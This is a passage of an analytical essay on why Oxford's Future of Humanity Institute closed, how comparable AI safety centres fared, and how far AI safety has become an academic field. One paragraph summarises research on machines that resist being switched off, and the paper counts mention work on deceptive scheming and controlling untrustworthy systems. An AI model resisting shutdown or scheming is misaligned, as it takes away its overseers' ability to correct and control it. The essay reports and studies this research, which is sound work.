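- FHI could join one of Oxford's colleges.
- The physics faculty could become its host.
- FHI could become a spin-out, an independent organisation outside the university.

Hiring a chief executive would have addressed Cotton-Barratt's criticisms most directly, and FHI could have stayed where it was. It isn't clear why this didn't happen. A transfer to the physics faculty got as far as discussions, and Ough reports only a suspicion among FHI staff that the philosophers sabotaged it. Many staff did not want to leave Oxford altogether because they valued the connection. That was reasonable in 2020, when they could hope the freeze would end soon, but it became harder to defend each year as they lost colleagues.

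### FTX, the old email and the closure

In the summer of 2022 FHI's prospects seemed to improve. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was planning to give large sums to projects on humanity's long-term future, and some FHI staff travelled to the Bahamas to see his circle. FHI's main problem was that it could not hire, and it already had an unspent grant, so more money would not have solved it. At best, his support might have made it easier for FHI to leave the university. FTX collapsed that November, a month later than Ough says, and the discovery of a huge fraud damaged the reputation of effective altruism and of groups close to it, including FHI.

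On 9 January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for an email he had sent to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996, when he was 23. In it he had claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people, and had written out a racial slur when describing how others would hear the claim. Émile Torres, a critic of his ideas about the long-term future, had found the email, and Bostrom published it himself because he expected Torres to do so. He repudiated the email as "disgusting" and wrote that whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups was not his area of expertise. Critics took the email and the apology as evidence that eugenics lay behind his philosophy, and some FHI staff disapproved of the apology.

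The university suspended Bostrom while it investigated, and barred him from contacting his colleagues or doing any work for FHI. When the staff asked what would happen to the institute, the university told them this was a matter for the director, whom they could not consult. In August 2023 the university told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere. He returned to work, but FHI had been without its director for much of the year, at a time when it urgently needed to negotiate.

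Some people at FHI may already have been preparing to work outside Oxford. As readers of Sandberg's report pointed out on the EA Forum, a company called the Macrostrategy Research Initiative was registered that August, and Bostrom's website listed him as its principal researcher when FHI closed.

In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff. Timpson had probably stepped down as chair by then. In an issue of the faculty's magazine that appears to date from 2022, he wrote that Ursula Coope would take over that autumn. Bad relations with Timpson might help to explain the freeze, but someone else was probably chair when the faculty made the final decision.

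In March 2024 a university IT worker told Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, that the institute was closing and that he would have to return his computer. FHI closed the following month. Bostrom told Ough that he was relieved, because he had expected the faculty to let the institute "bleed out".

Oxford said publicly that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided to close FHI after doing so. It recognised the institute's "important contribution" and expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue the work. Bostrom says the university told him privately that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. He asked whether the email had played any part, and the university said no. According to Ough, Oxford has not contradicted this account.

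### Which explanations fit the dates

| Explanation | When the problem arose | Could it have led to the freeze in 2020? | Could it have led to the closure in 2024? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few administrators | Mainly from 2018, as FHI grew | Yes | Less easily, because FHI had shrunk |
| FHI's size relative to its host | 2018 to 2020 | Yes | Not by itself |
| Different academic values | From the start | Yes, but it doesn't explain the timing | Yes |
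| Poor management of the relationship | By the early 2010s | Yes, but it doesn't explain the timing | Yes |
| FTX and the email | November 2022 and January 2023 | No | Possibly |

FHI's growth is the explanation that best fits the start of the freeze. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), a personal post about the closure, Sandberg compares Oxford to a coral reef with many small holes where colourful fish can hide. He writes that FHI outgrew its hole and had to enlarge it, which upset the neighbours.

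Ough goes further and writes that FHI had become larger than the body that housed it. This is wrong if it refers to headcount. In its submission to the national assessment, the University of Oxford counted 34 staff at FHI, against 55 professors and associate professors in the faculty and more than 150 professional philosophers in all. But FHI had half of the 67 people in the faculty's three older centres and accounted for £8.2 million of the roughly £27 million in outside research funding the faculty won over the assessment period. The faculty also acknowledged that administrative support was particularly important while its centres were growing so fast.

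If FHI's growth caused the crisis, Open Philanthropy's grant contributed to it, because the money encouraged FHI to expand much faster than its relationship with the faculty, or the faculty's small administrative team, could support. None of the reservations that Open Philanthropy published in 2017 concerned FHI's host department.

Neither FHI's growth nor the university's own explanation accounts for why the freeze continued after FHI had shrunk. The faculty might well have lacked the staff to administer an institute of 40 people, but by 2024 far fewer were left. Oxford was also willing to host other work on AI. It had opened the Institute for Ethics in AI just before the freeze, and within four months of closing FHI it announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, promising "big-picture thinking" about AI. The Global Priorities Institute, another of the faculty's centres, also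 stayed open after FHI closed.

The faculty could fairly reply that a centre needs less administration if it follows the rules than if it fights them. One badly handled grant or visa can take an administrator more time than ten routine ones. So when Oxford said it lacked the capacity to manage FHI, it may have been referring partly to FHI's behaviour.

The older problems of values and management had existed for years without leading to a freeze, so they can't by themselves explain the events of 2020. But they explain why the faculty had so little reason to help when FHI became expensive to run. One academic from another department told Ough that Oxford's philosophers didn't have much regard for the institute. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, told Ough that signs of trouble were ignored under Bostrom's "autocratic leadership". She thinks stubbornness, though useful in a philosopher,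 is a poor quality in someone who has to lead an institute through university politics.

Most likely, rapid growth turned a bad relationship into a serious burden, the faculty responded with a freeze, and the lobbying and the leaked letter then made a settlement harder. FTX and the email came too late to cause any of this, but they could have made the faculty less willing to rescue FHI in late 2023. What the university told Bostrom doesn't rule this out, because an institution facing complaints about discrimination has good reason not to link a closure to an employee's views after clearing him.

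The new chair and the large award both arrived in 2018, so the dates do not show which did more harm. It is also unclear whether the philosophy faculty was unable to administer FHI or no longer wanted to, since either would have led to the same refusals. If FHI's staff were right that the faculty blocked the move to physics, lack of capacity cannot have been the only reason, because the move would have relieved the faculty of the work. The faculty's minutes or its letters to the vice-chancellor might settle the question, but Oxford does not appear to have published them.

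### FHI's view of its successes and failures

Sandberg accepts in his final report that FHI was partly to blame. He writes that it did not invest enough in university politics to build a stable relationship with the faculty, and that it made "serious missteps" in dealing with other parts of Oxford because it misjudged how people would take its messages. He recommends finding friendly people inside the university who can explain each side to the other. He also thinks FHI kept its informal early structure for too long. Four people can settle most things over lunch, but an institute of 40 needs managers who can make decisions without the director.

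In his personal post he adds an intellectual failing: FHI's researchers shared a view of the world and its future that may have needed more challenge. He hopes future organisations will resemble FHI without thinking alike.

Sandberg credits FHI with taking up subjects before they were fashionable and keeping at them for years, bringing together people from many disciplines, and hiring administrators who understood the research and often joined in. He still recommends shielding unusual researchers from the university's bureaucracy and giving little weight to credentials or mainstream acceptance, though he warns against ignoring institutional politics. It is hard to do both. The shielding worked because researchers had little to do with the faculty, so few philosophers outside FHI had any stake in its survival.

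His defence of short contracts has a similar problem. Chappell objected that they deter established academics, especially those with families, who would have to give up a permanent post. FHI would have benefited from a few more such people, because Oxford's professors and associate professors largely decide the philosophy faculty's direction. A junior researcher with eighteen months left on a contract has neither the standing nor the time to win them over.

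Sandberg's main lesson for funders is that long-term grants and grants with fewer restrictions on subject are worth more than large ones. FHI's history partly supports him. It produced *Superintelligence* on modest, long-term funding and never managed to spend a large part of its biggest award. But the 2018 award was already fairly flexible about subjects, and more years to spend it would not have helped while the faculty refused to approve new staff.

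Permanent posts might have helped more. If Open Philanthropy had offered the same £13.4 million as an endowment that paid out 4% a year, and each researcher cost £100,000 a year, FHI could have employed five people indefinitely instead of about 45 for three years. Five permanent researchers would have trained far fewer young people, but the faculty would have had a small, predictable group to administer, and it could not have closed FHI just by letting contracts run out. Open Philanthropy would have had to persuade the philosophers to accept the posts, and that conversation would have shown both sides how much of FHI the faculty was willing to keep.

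## Two other Oxford institutes, and what separates the centres that lasted

The histories of two other institutes help to test the explanations for FHI's closure. FHI's largest team left Oxford in 2021 and became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which kept one of FHI's subjects and now has about as many staff as FHI had at its peak. The Global Priorities Institute stayed in the philosophy faculty that had hosted FHI. It worked in a more conventional way than FHI and published in journals that philosophers and economists respect, but it closed in July 2025.

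### Why the governance team left

According to GovAI, Allan Dafoe started a research group on the global politics of AI at Yale in 2016, began a similar programme at FHI in 2017 and founded GovAI there in 2018. He was then an associate professor at Oxford. In 2021 he had the chance to take a senior job at DeepMind. The university said that he could not hold both posts, and that GovAI's status as an Oxford centre depended on his appointment. In *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, GovAI's staff gave this as the reason for leaving Oxford. They had already considered setting up an independent organisation, because it would have much less administration and more room to expand. Most of the group's members also worked at other universities, companies and think tanks.

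Sandberg gives a different reason, writing that the team left "to escape bureaucratic restrictions" imposed by the faculty's administrators. Both accounts can be true. Dafoe's new job explains the timing of the move, and the restrictions help to explain why the team didn't look for another director and stay. The hiring freeze had begun in late 2020, so the faculty would have had to approve a replacement while it was refusing almost all new staff.

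The staff who announced the move had reason to be tactful, because several colleagues who hoped to join the new organisation still needed the university's permission. Ben Garfinkel, who took over as acting director, was a little more open in his review of 2021. He wrote that leaving had given GovAI more flexibility in operations, programme design, hiring and fundraising, the last two of which the faculty had frozen.

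Oxford may have had a good reason to refuse the joint appointment. A reader of GovAI's announcement asked how an organisation led partly by a DeepMind employee could study the regulation of AI companies, when regulation might lower the share price of DeepMind's owner, Alphabet. GovAI's staff promised that people would stand aside from decisions in which they had a clear conflict of interest, and planned a board with no majority from industry, government or academia. These were sensible precautions, but GovAI needed them partly because its founder, Dafoe, had gone to work for a company it studied. In the end Dafoe became president while Garfinkel ran the organisation, and Dafoe left the board in 2024.

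### GovAI as an independent organisation

GovAI needed someone to employ its staff and hold its money. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, became its fiscal sponsor, meaning it lent GovAI its legal status and handled much of the administration. Garfinkel and his colleagues also raised $3.8 million for the next few years. In 2024 GovAI left its sponsor, by then called Effective Ventures, and set up its own non-profit companies in the United States and Britain. Its operations team more than doubled in size that year, partly to take over the sponsor's work, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025).

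Most of its growth is recent:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff at the end of the year | About 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Spending | Not listed | $6.07 million | $11.9 million |
| People on three-month fellowships | 24 | 36 | 81 |
| Applications for fellowships | 670 | 9,700 | 18,000 |

The figures for 2025 come from GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), though Garfinkel puts the number of fellows at 74 in the introduction. GovAI's spending that year was worth about £9 million, twice what all of FHI could have received each year from its 2018 award.

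Leaving Oxford made this growth possible, since a team under a hiring freeze cannot go from 20 people to 40 in two years. But leaving was probably not the main cause, because GovAI still had only about 20 staff more than two years later. It grew fastest in 2024 and 2025, when governments were writing rules for AI and many more people wanted to work on them. GovAI also had advantages that the rest of FHI lacked, including that its subject was in rising demand and most of its members already lived outside Oxford. If the whole of FHI had left in 2021, its philosophers might have found it harder to raise money.

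GovAI still depends on a few donors, and losing one or two large ones could stop it from hiring, though no faculty can now do so. Open Philanthropy lists $13 million in grants to it between 2020 and February 2025, all but $450,000 of it from after the departure. The EA Forum's wiki entry *Centre for the Governance of AI* lists about $3.8 million in funding up to July 2022 from Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Effective Altruism Funds, of which Open Philanthropy had given roughly 80%. The equivalent figure for CHAI at about the same time was 95%. GovAI has since found other supporters, such as Longview Philanthropy, but in its report on 2024 it still described its number of donors as relatively small and planned to hire a professional fundraiser.

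### GovAI's present work and what it gave up

Much of GovAI's research now concerns particular dangers and the rules that might reduce them. In a December 2025 report, for example, Luca Righetti considered what would happen if AI increased the share of science graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack. He estimated that the chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic in any year would rise from 0.15% to 1%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. These figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so the result depends heavily on how severe he expects such an epidemic to be. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the work and gave similar central estimates, but all the forecasts were very uncertain.

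GovAI's staff also work directly with governments and companies. Markus Anderljung, its director of policy and research, was a vice-chair in drafting a European code of practice on how companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models can meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. For 2026, GovAI planned to expand its research team by 25–50%, host about 100 fellows and begin work on how states use AI, including for military purposes.

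This work suits an independent organisation better than a philosophy faculty, but having left the university, GovAI cannot award degrees and so cannot train doctoral students as CHAI does. Garfinkel took his doctorate at Oxford, while the people GovAI now trains stay for three months or a year. About 60% of former fellows have longer-term jobs in AI governance a year after they finish, and many go to government bodies, think tanks and AI companies. The fellowships supply those employers quickly, but they will not by themselves produce professors who can supervise the next generation.

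Losing Oxford's name seems to have done GovAI little harm. In 2024 its researchers published in *Science* and at a leading machine learning conference, and in 2025 it had more than 200 applicants for each fellowship. But the team had spent four years building a reputation at Oxford before it left, so it is impossible to tell whether an unknown charity founded in 2017 would have attracted the same people. GovAI also stayed in the city of Oxford until April 2025, when it moved to central London to be closer to officials, other organisations and a larger pool of recruits.

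### The Global Priorities Institute

Global priorities research is the study of which problems people should work on to do the most good. The Global Priorities Institute opened in 2018 and studied this question through philosophy, economics and later psychology. Its founding director, Hilary Greaves, was an Oxford philosophy professor, so the institute began under a senior member of its host faculty.

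Like FHI, the Global Priorities Institute studied the distant future, human extinction and AI, but its researchers wrote mainly for academic journals. Its closing page lists papers in *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *Philosophical Studies*, and its affiliated economists published in *Econometrica* and the *American Economic Review*. Fourteen people from its training programme for future economics doctoral students went on to universities such as Stanford, MIT and the London School of Economics. FHI's former assistant director thought Oxford's philosophers valued this kind of academic "currency".

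Some of this research bears directly on AI safety. Elliott Thornley worked on a problem that CHAI and Stuart Armstrong had studied earlier, how to build a machine that does not resist being switched off. He argued that machines with apparently reasonable preferences will often try to control their own off switch. He proposed giving a machine preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. Such a robot would rather sort ten boxes in an hour than five, but it would have no preference between working for one hour and working for two, so it would have no reason to spend effort protecting the switch or pressing it. His main paper on the problem appeared in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024, and he and several co-authors have since worked on training systems to behave this way.

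The institute also hosted critics of the ideas it shared with FHI. David Thorstad published papers there arguing that others had exaggerated the value of reducing existential risk, and that a rapid "intelligence explosion" was unlikely. Teruji Thomas challenged the "anthropic shadow", the idea that we may underestimate some dangers because nobody survives to record the worst outcomes. Bostrom and Sandberg had helped to develop that idea, and Sandberg later thought FHI had lacked this kind of challenge. A philosophy faculty could more easily defend an institute whose staff argued in print about its main assumptions.

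The two institutes also seem to have fared differently with the faculty. Greaves's successor was the economist Eva Vivalt, who took leave from the University of Toronto to run the institute. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, she proposed more work with data, a larger network of outside economists and a move into psychology. The institute hired a few researchers in AI and psychology while she was director. FHI was still under its freeze, so the faculty had not stopped all of its centres from recruiting. In a footnote, Ough cites the Global Priorities Institute as an organisation that survived the faculty's bureaucracy because it was less eccentric than FHI and easier for academics to recognise as scholarship.

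The Global Priorities Institute closed only 15 months after FHI, and no published statement from the institute explains why. On its closing page, it gave the date and said that other researchers would continue parts of its work. Vivalt had resigned earlier for personal reasons, leaving Adam Bales as acting director. She said then that money was harder to get than it had been, but that the institute depended less on Open Philanthropy than outsiders thought. She also saw it as a sign of success that most global priorities research now happened at other universities. Any of these may have contributed, but she was not explaining a decision to close.

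The institute had been given substantial funding. In February 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended £2,065,000 for its running costs, to be paid through Effective Ventures. That October it recommended a further £2,395,000, partly through Effective Ventures and partly through Oxford, according to Good Ventures' *Global Priorities Institute*. The two grants together were worth about $5.6 million. The institute closed 21 months after the October award, so it may have run out of money, but a centre can also close while it still has money if nobody suitable wants to lead it. There is no public evidence that the faculty forced it out as it did FHI.

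British universities close interdisciplinary institutes in other subjects too. In June 2026 a student magazine at University College London reported that the university would close its Institute of Advanced Studies, which worked across the humanities and social sciences, after 11 years. The institute's members blamed a falling regard for those subjects in British universities (Wright, 2026, *UCL to close progressive Institute of Advanced Studies*). Seven years may not be unusually short for an institute of this kind, and FHI's 19 may be rather long.

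### Comparing the four centres

| | CHAI | FHI | GovAI | Global Priorities Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director's standing with the host | High: Russell was a senior professor in the subject | Low: Bostrom had little to do with the faculty | Mixed: Dafoe was an Oxford associate professor, but a political scientist among philosophers | High under Greaves, lower under visiting and acting directors |
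| Fit with the host's subject | Good | Poor: most staff were not philosophers | Poor | Good in philosophy, weaker in economics and psychology |
| Size relative to the host | Small | Large: 34 staff beside 55 professors and associate professors | FHI's largest team | Smaller than FHI |
| Open Philanthropy's share of funding | 95% of three recorded sources by 2022 | Largest donor from 2017, share unknown | About 80% of the same three sources by 2022 | Major donor, share unknown |
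| Main output | Conference papers and doctorates | Books, reports and new concepts | Policy research and short fellowships | Journal papers |
| Freedom to leave | Low: its professors and students belong to universities | Moderate, but many staff wanted to stay | High: most members were already elsewhere | Unclear |
| Outcome | Still at Berkeley in 2026 | Closed in April 2024 | Independent since 2021 and growing | Closed in July 2025 |

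Dependence on one donor does not distinguish the centres that survived from those that closed. On the available figures, CHAI relied on Open Philanthropy more heavily than GovAI did, and both are still running, though perhaps only because the donor has not yet stopped paying. The Global Priorities Institute closed despite its conventional output, which may have kept it on better terms with the faculty while it was open.

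The more promising explanation is that a centre needs either a senior member of its host department to defend it or a practical way to leave. Russell could defend CHAI because he was an established professor with other professors beside him. Two of them, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, took jobs at AI companies at different times, and CHAI carried on. When Dafoe wanted to take such a job, GovAI could not remain an Oxford centre, but it could leave. Once FHI's relations with the faculty broke down, it had no such defender, and it had no practical way to leave because many of its staff were unwilling to give up the university. The Global Priorities Institute started strongly under Greaves and closed after she handed over to directors with less standing in Oxford, though her departure may have had nothing to do with the closure.

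Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which opened in 2012, partly fits this explanation. Its founders included Huw Price, a Cambridge philosophy professor, Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who could help with money. Few people at Cambridge could have dismissed Rees or Price as outsiders. CSER studied many of the same dangers as FHI and fitted no better into a single department, yet it was still running more than a decade later. Its first executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, brought experience from FHI and for a time worked for both institutes. CSER may have lasted because of its founders' standing, Ó hÉigeartaigh's experience or Cambridge's different way of running such centres.

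Four or five cases can prove very little. Suppose that none of the six features in the table affects survival, and that each centre has or lacks each feature by the toss of a coin. Any one feature then has a 1 in 16 chance of appearing in both survivors and neither of the centres that closed. The chance that at least one of the six does so is

1 − (15/16)^6 ≈ 32%.

With CSER as a fifth case, the chance falls to about 17%. It is higher if one also accepts explanations that combine two features, such as "a senior defender or a way to leave". The evidence is weaker than this calculation implies, because three of the centres shared a faculty and GovAI began as part of FHI. Someone who already knows which centres closed can also find a reason to call a director's standing high or low. The comparison can suggest risks for a funder to check, but it cannot show how large they are.

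### Terms a funder could write into a grant

A funder can negotiate with a university before paying, though it cannot choose the next department chair. Open Philanthropy was in its strongest position to negotiate with Oxford in 2018, just before it made its largest award to FHI. By the time FHI asked Open Philanthropy to approach the vice-chancellor, the faculty had much less reason to listen to the funder.

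An agreement with the faculty on its right to hire would have helped FHI most. The faculty could have promised to approve a certain number of posts each year, decide on each within six weeks, and let FHI apply for other grants. In return, the faculty would probably have wanted help with the extra work. Two more administrators at £50,000 a year each would have cost £300,000 over three years, about 2% of the £13.4 million award. Open Philanthropy did later pay for FHI's administration, but only after the freeze had begun.

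The faculty might have refused these terms, but Open Philanthropy would then have learned two years before the freeze that FHI could not grow as planned, and could have offered a smaller grant or paid for a move. A promise to approve posts is also hard to enforce. The university would still be the legal employer and would need to be able to reject unsuitable candidates, and a foundation that sued it would be unlikely to get much cooperation afterwards.

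FHI would have benefited from arranging a second possible host early. Its talks with the physics faculty came only after relations with the philosophers had broken down. The Oxford Martin School would have been a more natural choice, because it had paid for FHI's first years, worked across departments and encouraged research that governments could use. It now houses the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI), where Toby Ord works, and AIGI's *Autumn Newsletter* reports that the group has expanded into a new office there. A grant could have named the school as FHI's next host if the faculty stopped approving posts. But both sides would have had to agree to this in 2018, and the university could still have closed FHI altogether if it wanted to.

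A clause making the funds transferable, so that they followed the researchers if they left, would have made less difference. At least £3 million (about $4 million) of the 2018 award was never committed, so Open Philanthropy could have offered it to a spin-out without such a clause. That was slightly more than GovAI raised when it left. FHI could probably have afforded to leave too, at least as a smaller organisation, so money was not the main thing keeping it at Oxford. The clause would still have helped with any money already in the university's accounts, because the faculty could not have kept that money while refusing to let FHI spend it.

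The 2018 award already paid FHI in stages, and this did not save it. Tying the later money to new recruits rewarded FHI for growing quickly, which the faculty was badly prepared to handle. The funder would have done better to release each stage only after the faculty had filled the previous posts without long delays and had enough administrators for the next ones. FHI would have grown more slowly and might have avoided the freeze.

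Open Philanthropy seems to have paid GovAI gradually. After a revision in March 2024, it listed GovAI's 2023 general support grant at $1.5 million, and it later listed the grant at $3 million. An independent organisation can absorb such increases more easily because it doesn't have to ask a department for each new post.

Reserves held outside the university would have solved some of FHI's practical problems. A charity could have employed the software engineers for FHI's COVID-19 forecasts, for example. FHI already had a suitable partner in Effective Ventures. The charity's *Trustees' Report* (2024), filed under the name Effective Ventures Foundation (UK), describes it as affiliated with both FHI and the Global Priorities Institute, and says that it had sometimes given them grants. A Future of Humanity Foundation also existed, and its name suggests that someone had already seen the need for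 an outside body to support FHI. Its former chief executive, Georg Arndt, became GovAI's chief of staff.

Outside money could not have lifted the freeze, and the faculty, which already distrusted FHI, might have seen a large outside fund as a way around its rules. The Global Priorities Institute closed even though Open Philanthropy had sent much of its funding for the institute through Effective Ventures. But a reserve could have kept FHI's researchers together after they lost their university posts. Paying ten people £80,000 each would have cost £800,000 and given them a year to find another host or set up on their own.

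## Whether AI safety became a normal academic subject

Open Philanthropy hoped that a well-funded centre would make AI safety an established part of machine learning. The subject is a far larger part of the field than it was in 2016, but it is less clear how established it is, or how much the centres contributed to this.

A subject is established in universities when people with no special attachment to it keep funding it. Some signs of this require more commitment than others. A major conference accepts thousands of papers a year, so accepting one more on safety requires almost none. A doctoral thesis takes up a supervisor's time for years, and a permanent professorship can commit a university to thirty years of salary. A public research programme has to compete with every other science for money. New centres also count, provided the donor who funded the earlier ones isn't also funding the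 new ones.

Nobody seems to count professorships or doctoral theses in AI safety, so two of the best measures of its academic standing are missing for both 2016 and today. Four of CHAI's former students became professors, but one centre's graduates can't show what happened across the whole field.

### Papers and researchers

The best figures are for conference papers. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Seven of the conferences cover machine learning and language processing, and three cover ethics. Silva defined safety research as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control.

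| Year | Safety papers | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

In 2025 safety overtook AI ethics, which had 1,213 papers. About 97% of the safety papers appeared at the seven mainstream conferences rather than at specialist safety meetings. The classification is imprecise in borderline cases. A second model matched the first 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was a main aim of a paper, and chance would have produced much of that agreement. But such errors are very unlikely to explain the thirteenfold rise in safety's share.

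There is no matching count for 2016. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) found a significant increase in research from 2015. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) dates the growth from 2016 and attributes it partly to the spread of deep learning.

Interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) make up 72% of the safety papers Silva counted. Researchers can work on any of these topics without believing that AI might cause a catastrophe, and companies can use the results to make products that follow instructions. Only 28 papers in six years were mainly about controlling untrustworthy systems, deceptive scheming, tests for dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Silva, who criticises the field for ignoring harm to Black communities, concludes that it rarely studies the catastrophes it warns about. That is a little unfair, since interpretability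 could also help prevent them. Still, the conferences have mostly accepted the parts of AI safety closest to what machine learning researchers were already doing.

Counts of people are much rougher. The EA Forum post *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety* estimates that there were about 400 people in 2022 and the equivalent of 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, 600 of them in technical research. Its author suspects that academic numbers grew faster. Silva's figures support this, because those 600 people would have had to write more than two main-conference papers each in 2025 to account for all the papers Silva counted, with joint papers counted only once. People left out of the estimate, probably including many academics, must have written a good share of those papers.

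### What AI researchers think

Surveys go back further than Silva's count. The 2016, 2019 and 2023 surveys covered people who had published at leading AI venues, while the 2024 survey covered people who had posted AI papers online.

| Year | Responses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 48% wanted safety research to have more priority |
| 2019 | 524 | 68% wanted it to have more priority |
| 2023 | 1,329 | 70% wanted it to have more priority |
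| 2024 | 4,260 | 3% worried most about existential risk and 4% about alignment and control |

The 2019 survey, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), defined safety broadly, as making AI more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what its operator intends. Few engineers would oppose that, so some of the rise since 2016 may come from the wording. But *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the report on the 2023 survey, used the 2016 definition again and still found 70%, only slightly more than in the summer of 2022. Most of the change in opinion therefore came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

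The 2023 survey also covered Russell's argument that an advanced AI will do exactly what you ask for, which may not be what you want. Of the researchers asked, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. They did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems, so they seem to have regarded it as a respectable subject but not a priority.

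O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, ran the 2024 survey and present its results as a corrective to the attention that existential risk receives. But they asked for the "one thing" that worried people most. The median respondent in 2023 gave AI a 5% chance of causing an outcome as bad as human extinction, and someone who believes that might still worry more about fraud. In 2024, 4.5% of respondents named bias and 4.0% named privacy. Both are undisputed academic subjects, and a similar share named alignment and control.

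All of these surveys had low response rates, and people with a stake in the subject ran some of them. Between 15% and 21% of those invited took part in the first three. In 2024 the researchers reported a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the survey, and only 4% of those invited gave usable answers. Open Philanthropy helped to pay for the 2019 survey through a grant to Oxford, and Allan Dafoe, then leading GovAI at FHI, was among its authors. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that the 2023 survey may have leaned towards alarm.

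People can support safety research without knowing much about it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts have had little exposure to the field's core ideas, and that those who knew least also worried least. This may be because learning about the subject makes people worry, or because people who are already worried are more likely to read about it.

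### New centres in 2025 and 2026

On 10 November 2026, New York State launched a research centre at Binghamton University, with more than 80 scientists who will test the most advanced AI models and study how to make them safer. According to *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026), donors led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg, gave $30 million, and the State University of New York (SUNY) added $25 million. The state is helping to pay for construction and running costs, and the scientists can use Empire AI, a $500 million computing project. Coefficient Giving is not among the named backers. In 2016, by contrast, Open Philanthropy knew of no other donor likely to fund CHAI soon.

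The 80 scientists will stay at their own universities, so they don't represent 80 new posts. This also avoids the arrangement that went wrong for FHI, in which a single department employed all the researchers. The interim co-directors are Greg Morrisett, the dean of Cornell Tech, and Jeannette Wing, Columbia's head of research (Keswani 2026, *Jeannette Wing, executive vice president for research, named co-director*). Neither works at Binghamton, and the centre still needs a permanent director.

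When the state announced the gift in January, SUNY (2026) described the centre as the first independent AI research centre at any public university in the United States. CHAI had been at Berkeley, a public university, for nine years, so the claim can be true only if "independent" has a special meaning.

Other universities have set up similar centres with less money, or at least with less publicity about it. The University of California, San Diego announced a centre on AI agents in late October 2026, where computer scientists and people from the arts and humanities will study alignment, evaluation and human oversight (Fox, *UC San Diego Launches Center for Principled Agentic Intelligence*). Earlier that month, the Stanford Center for AI Safety's *News & Events* page advertised its latest annual meeting. Announcing a centre costs little, though, and funded posts would be better evidence that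 AI safety has become a normal academic subject.

The chipmaker Nvidia pledged $250 million of computing power over five years for research in Britain on the safety and security of AI agents. *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026) lists Imperial College London and a laboratory that Imperial founded with Oxford and University College London among the beneficiaries. The pledge averages $50 million a year, about two and a half times the total of Open Philanthropy's listed grants for CHAI. But that figure is based on the price of Nvidia's kind of computing, and the pledge can't be used to pay students or professors. Imperial has not said which projects will use the computing power.

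### What caused the change

ChatGPT explains the growth in papers much better than it explains the change in opinion. About 90% of the increase in safety papers between 2020 and 2025 came after 2023, which fits the time academics would need to start new projects and get them through review. Language models probably contributed by giving safety researchers something to experiment on, rather than simply by making researchers more anxious about AI. A student who cared about alignment in 2016 could write a theory paper or build a toy example, but by 2023 such a student could also download a model and attack it. Greater anxiety should have produced a surge in ethics papers as well, yet their share stayed between 5% and 7% throughout.

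Company safety teams are a strong rival explanation. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five AI companies with six American universities, including Berkeley, from January 2020 to March 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for work on safety and reliability than any of the universities. The companies were especially influential in alignment and testing, which are much the same topics that now fill the conferences. CHAI's 2016 list of topics was mostly about what people value and how a machine could learn it. Silva's closest category, scalable oversight and value learning, has only 6% of the safety papers.

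In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among hundreds who signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). Hinton and Bengio had both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and a doctoral student could now cite them to a supervisor who dismissed the subject as science fiction. Governments followed, and Britain opened what is now its AI Security Institute that November. The government institutes came too late to start the field's growth, but they can hire academics' students and read their results.

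These causes are partly connected to the centres. The Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement, is run by Dan Hendrycks, a former CHAI student, and several company safety teams hired people from CHAI and FHI. Russell also served with Bengio on the steering committee of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda drawn up by academics, companies and governments. Strauss and colleagues, who dislike the emphasis on existential risk, write that this emphasis spread from companies into universities through centres like CHAI, but they don't try to measure the effect.

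CHAI's student researchers wrote 32 papers in the year to April 2023. Even if all 32 had been safety papers at Silva's ten conferences, they would have made up a fifth of the 2023 total, and the same number would be 2.5% of the 2025 total. CHAI could have been a noticeable part of the field before the boom, but others must have written nearly all the papers since.

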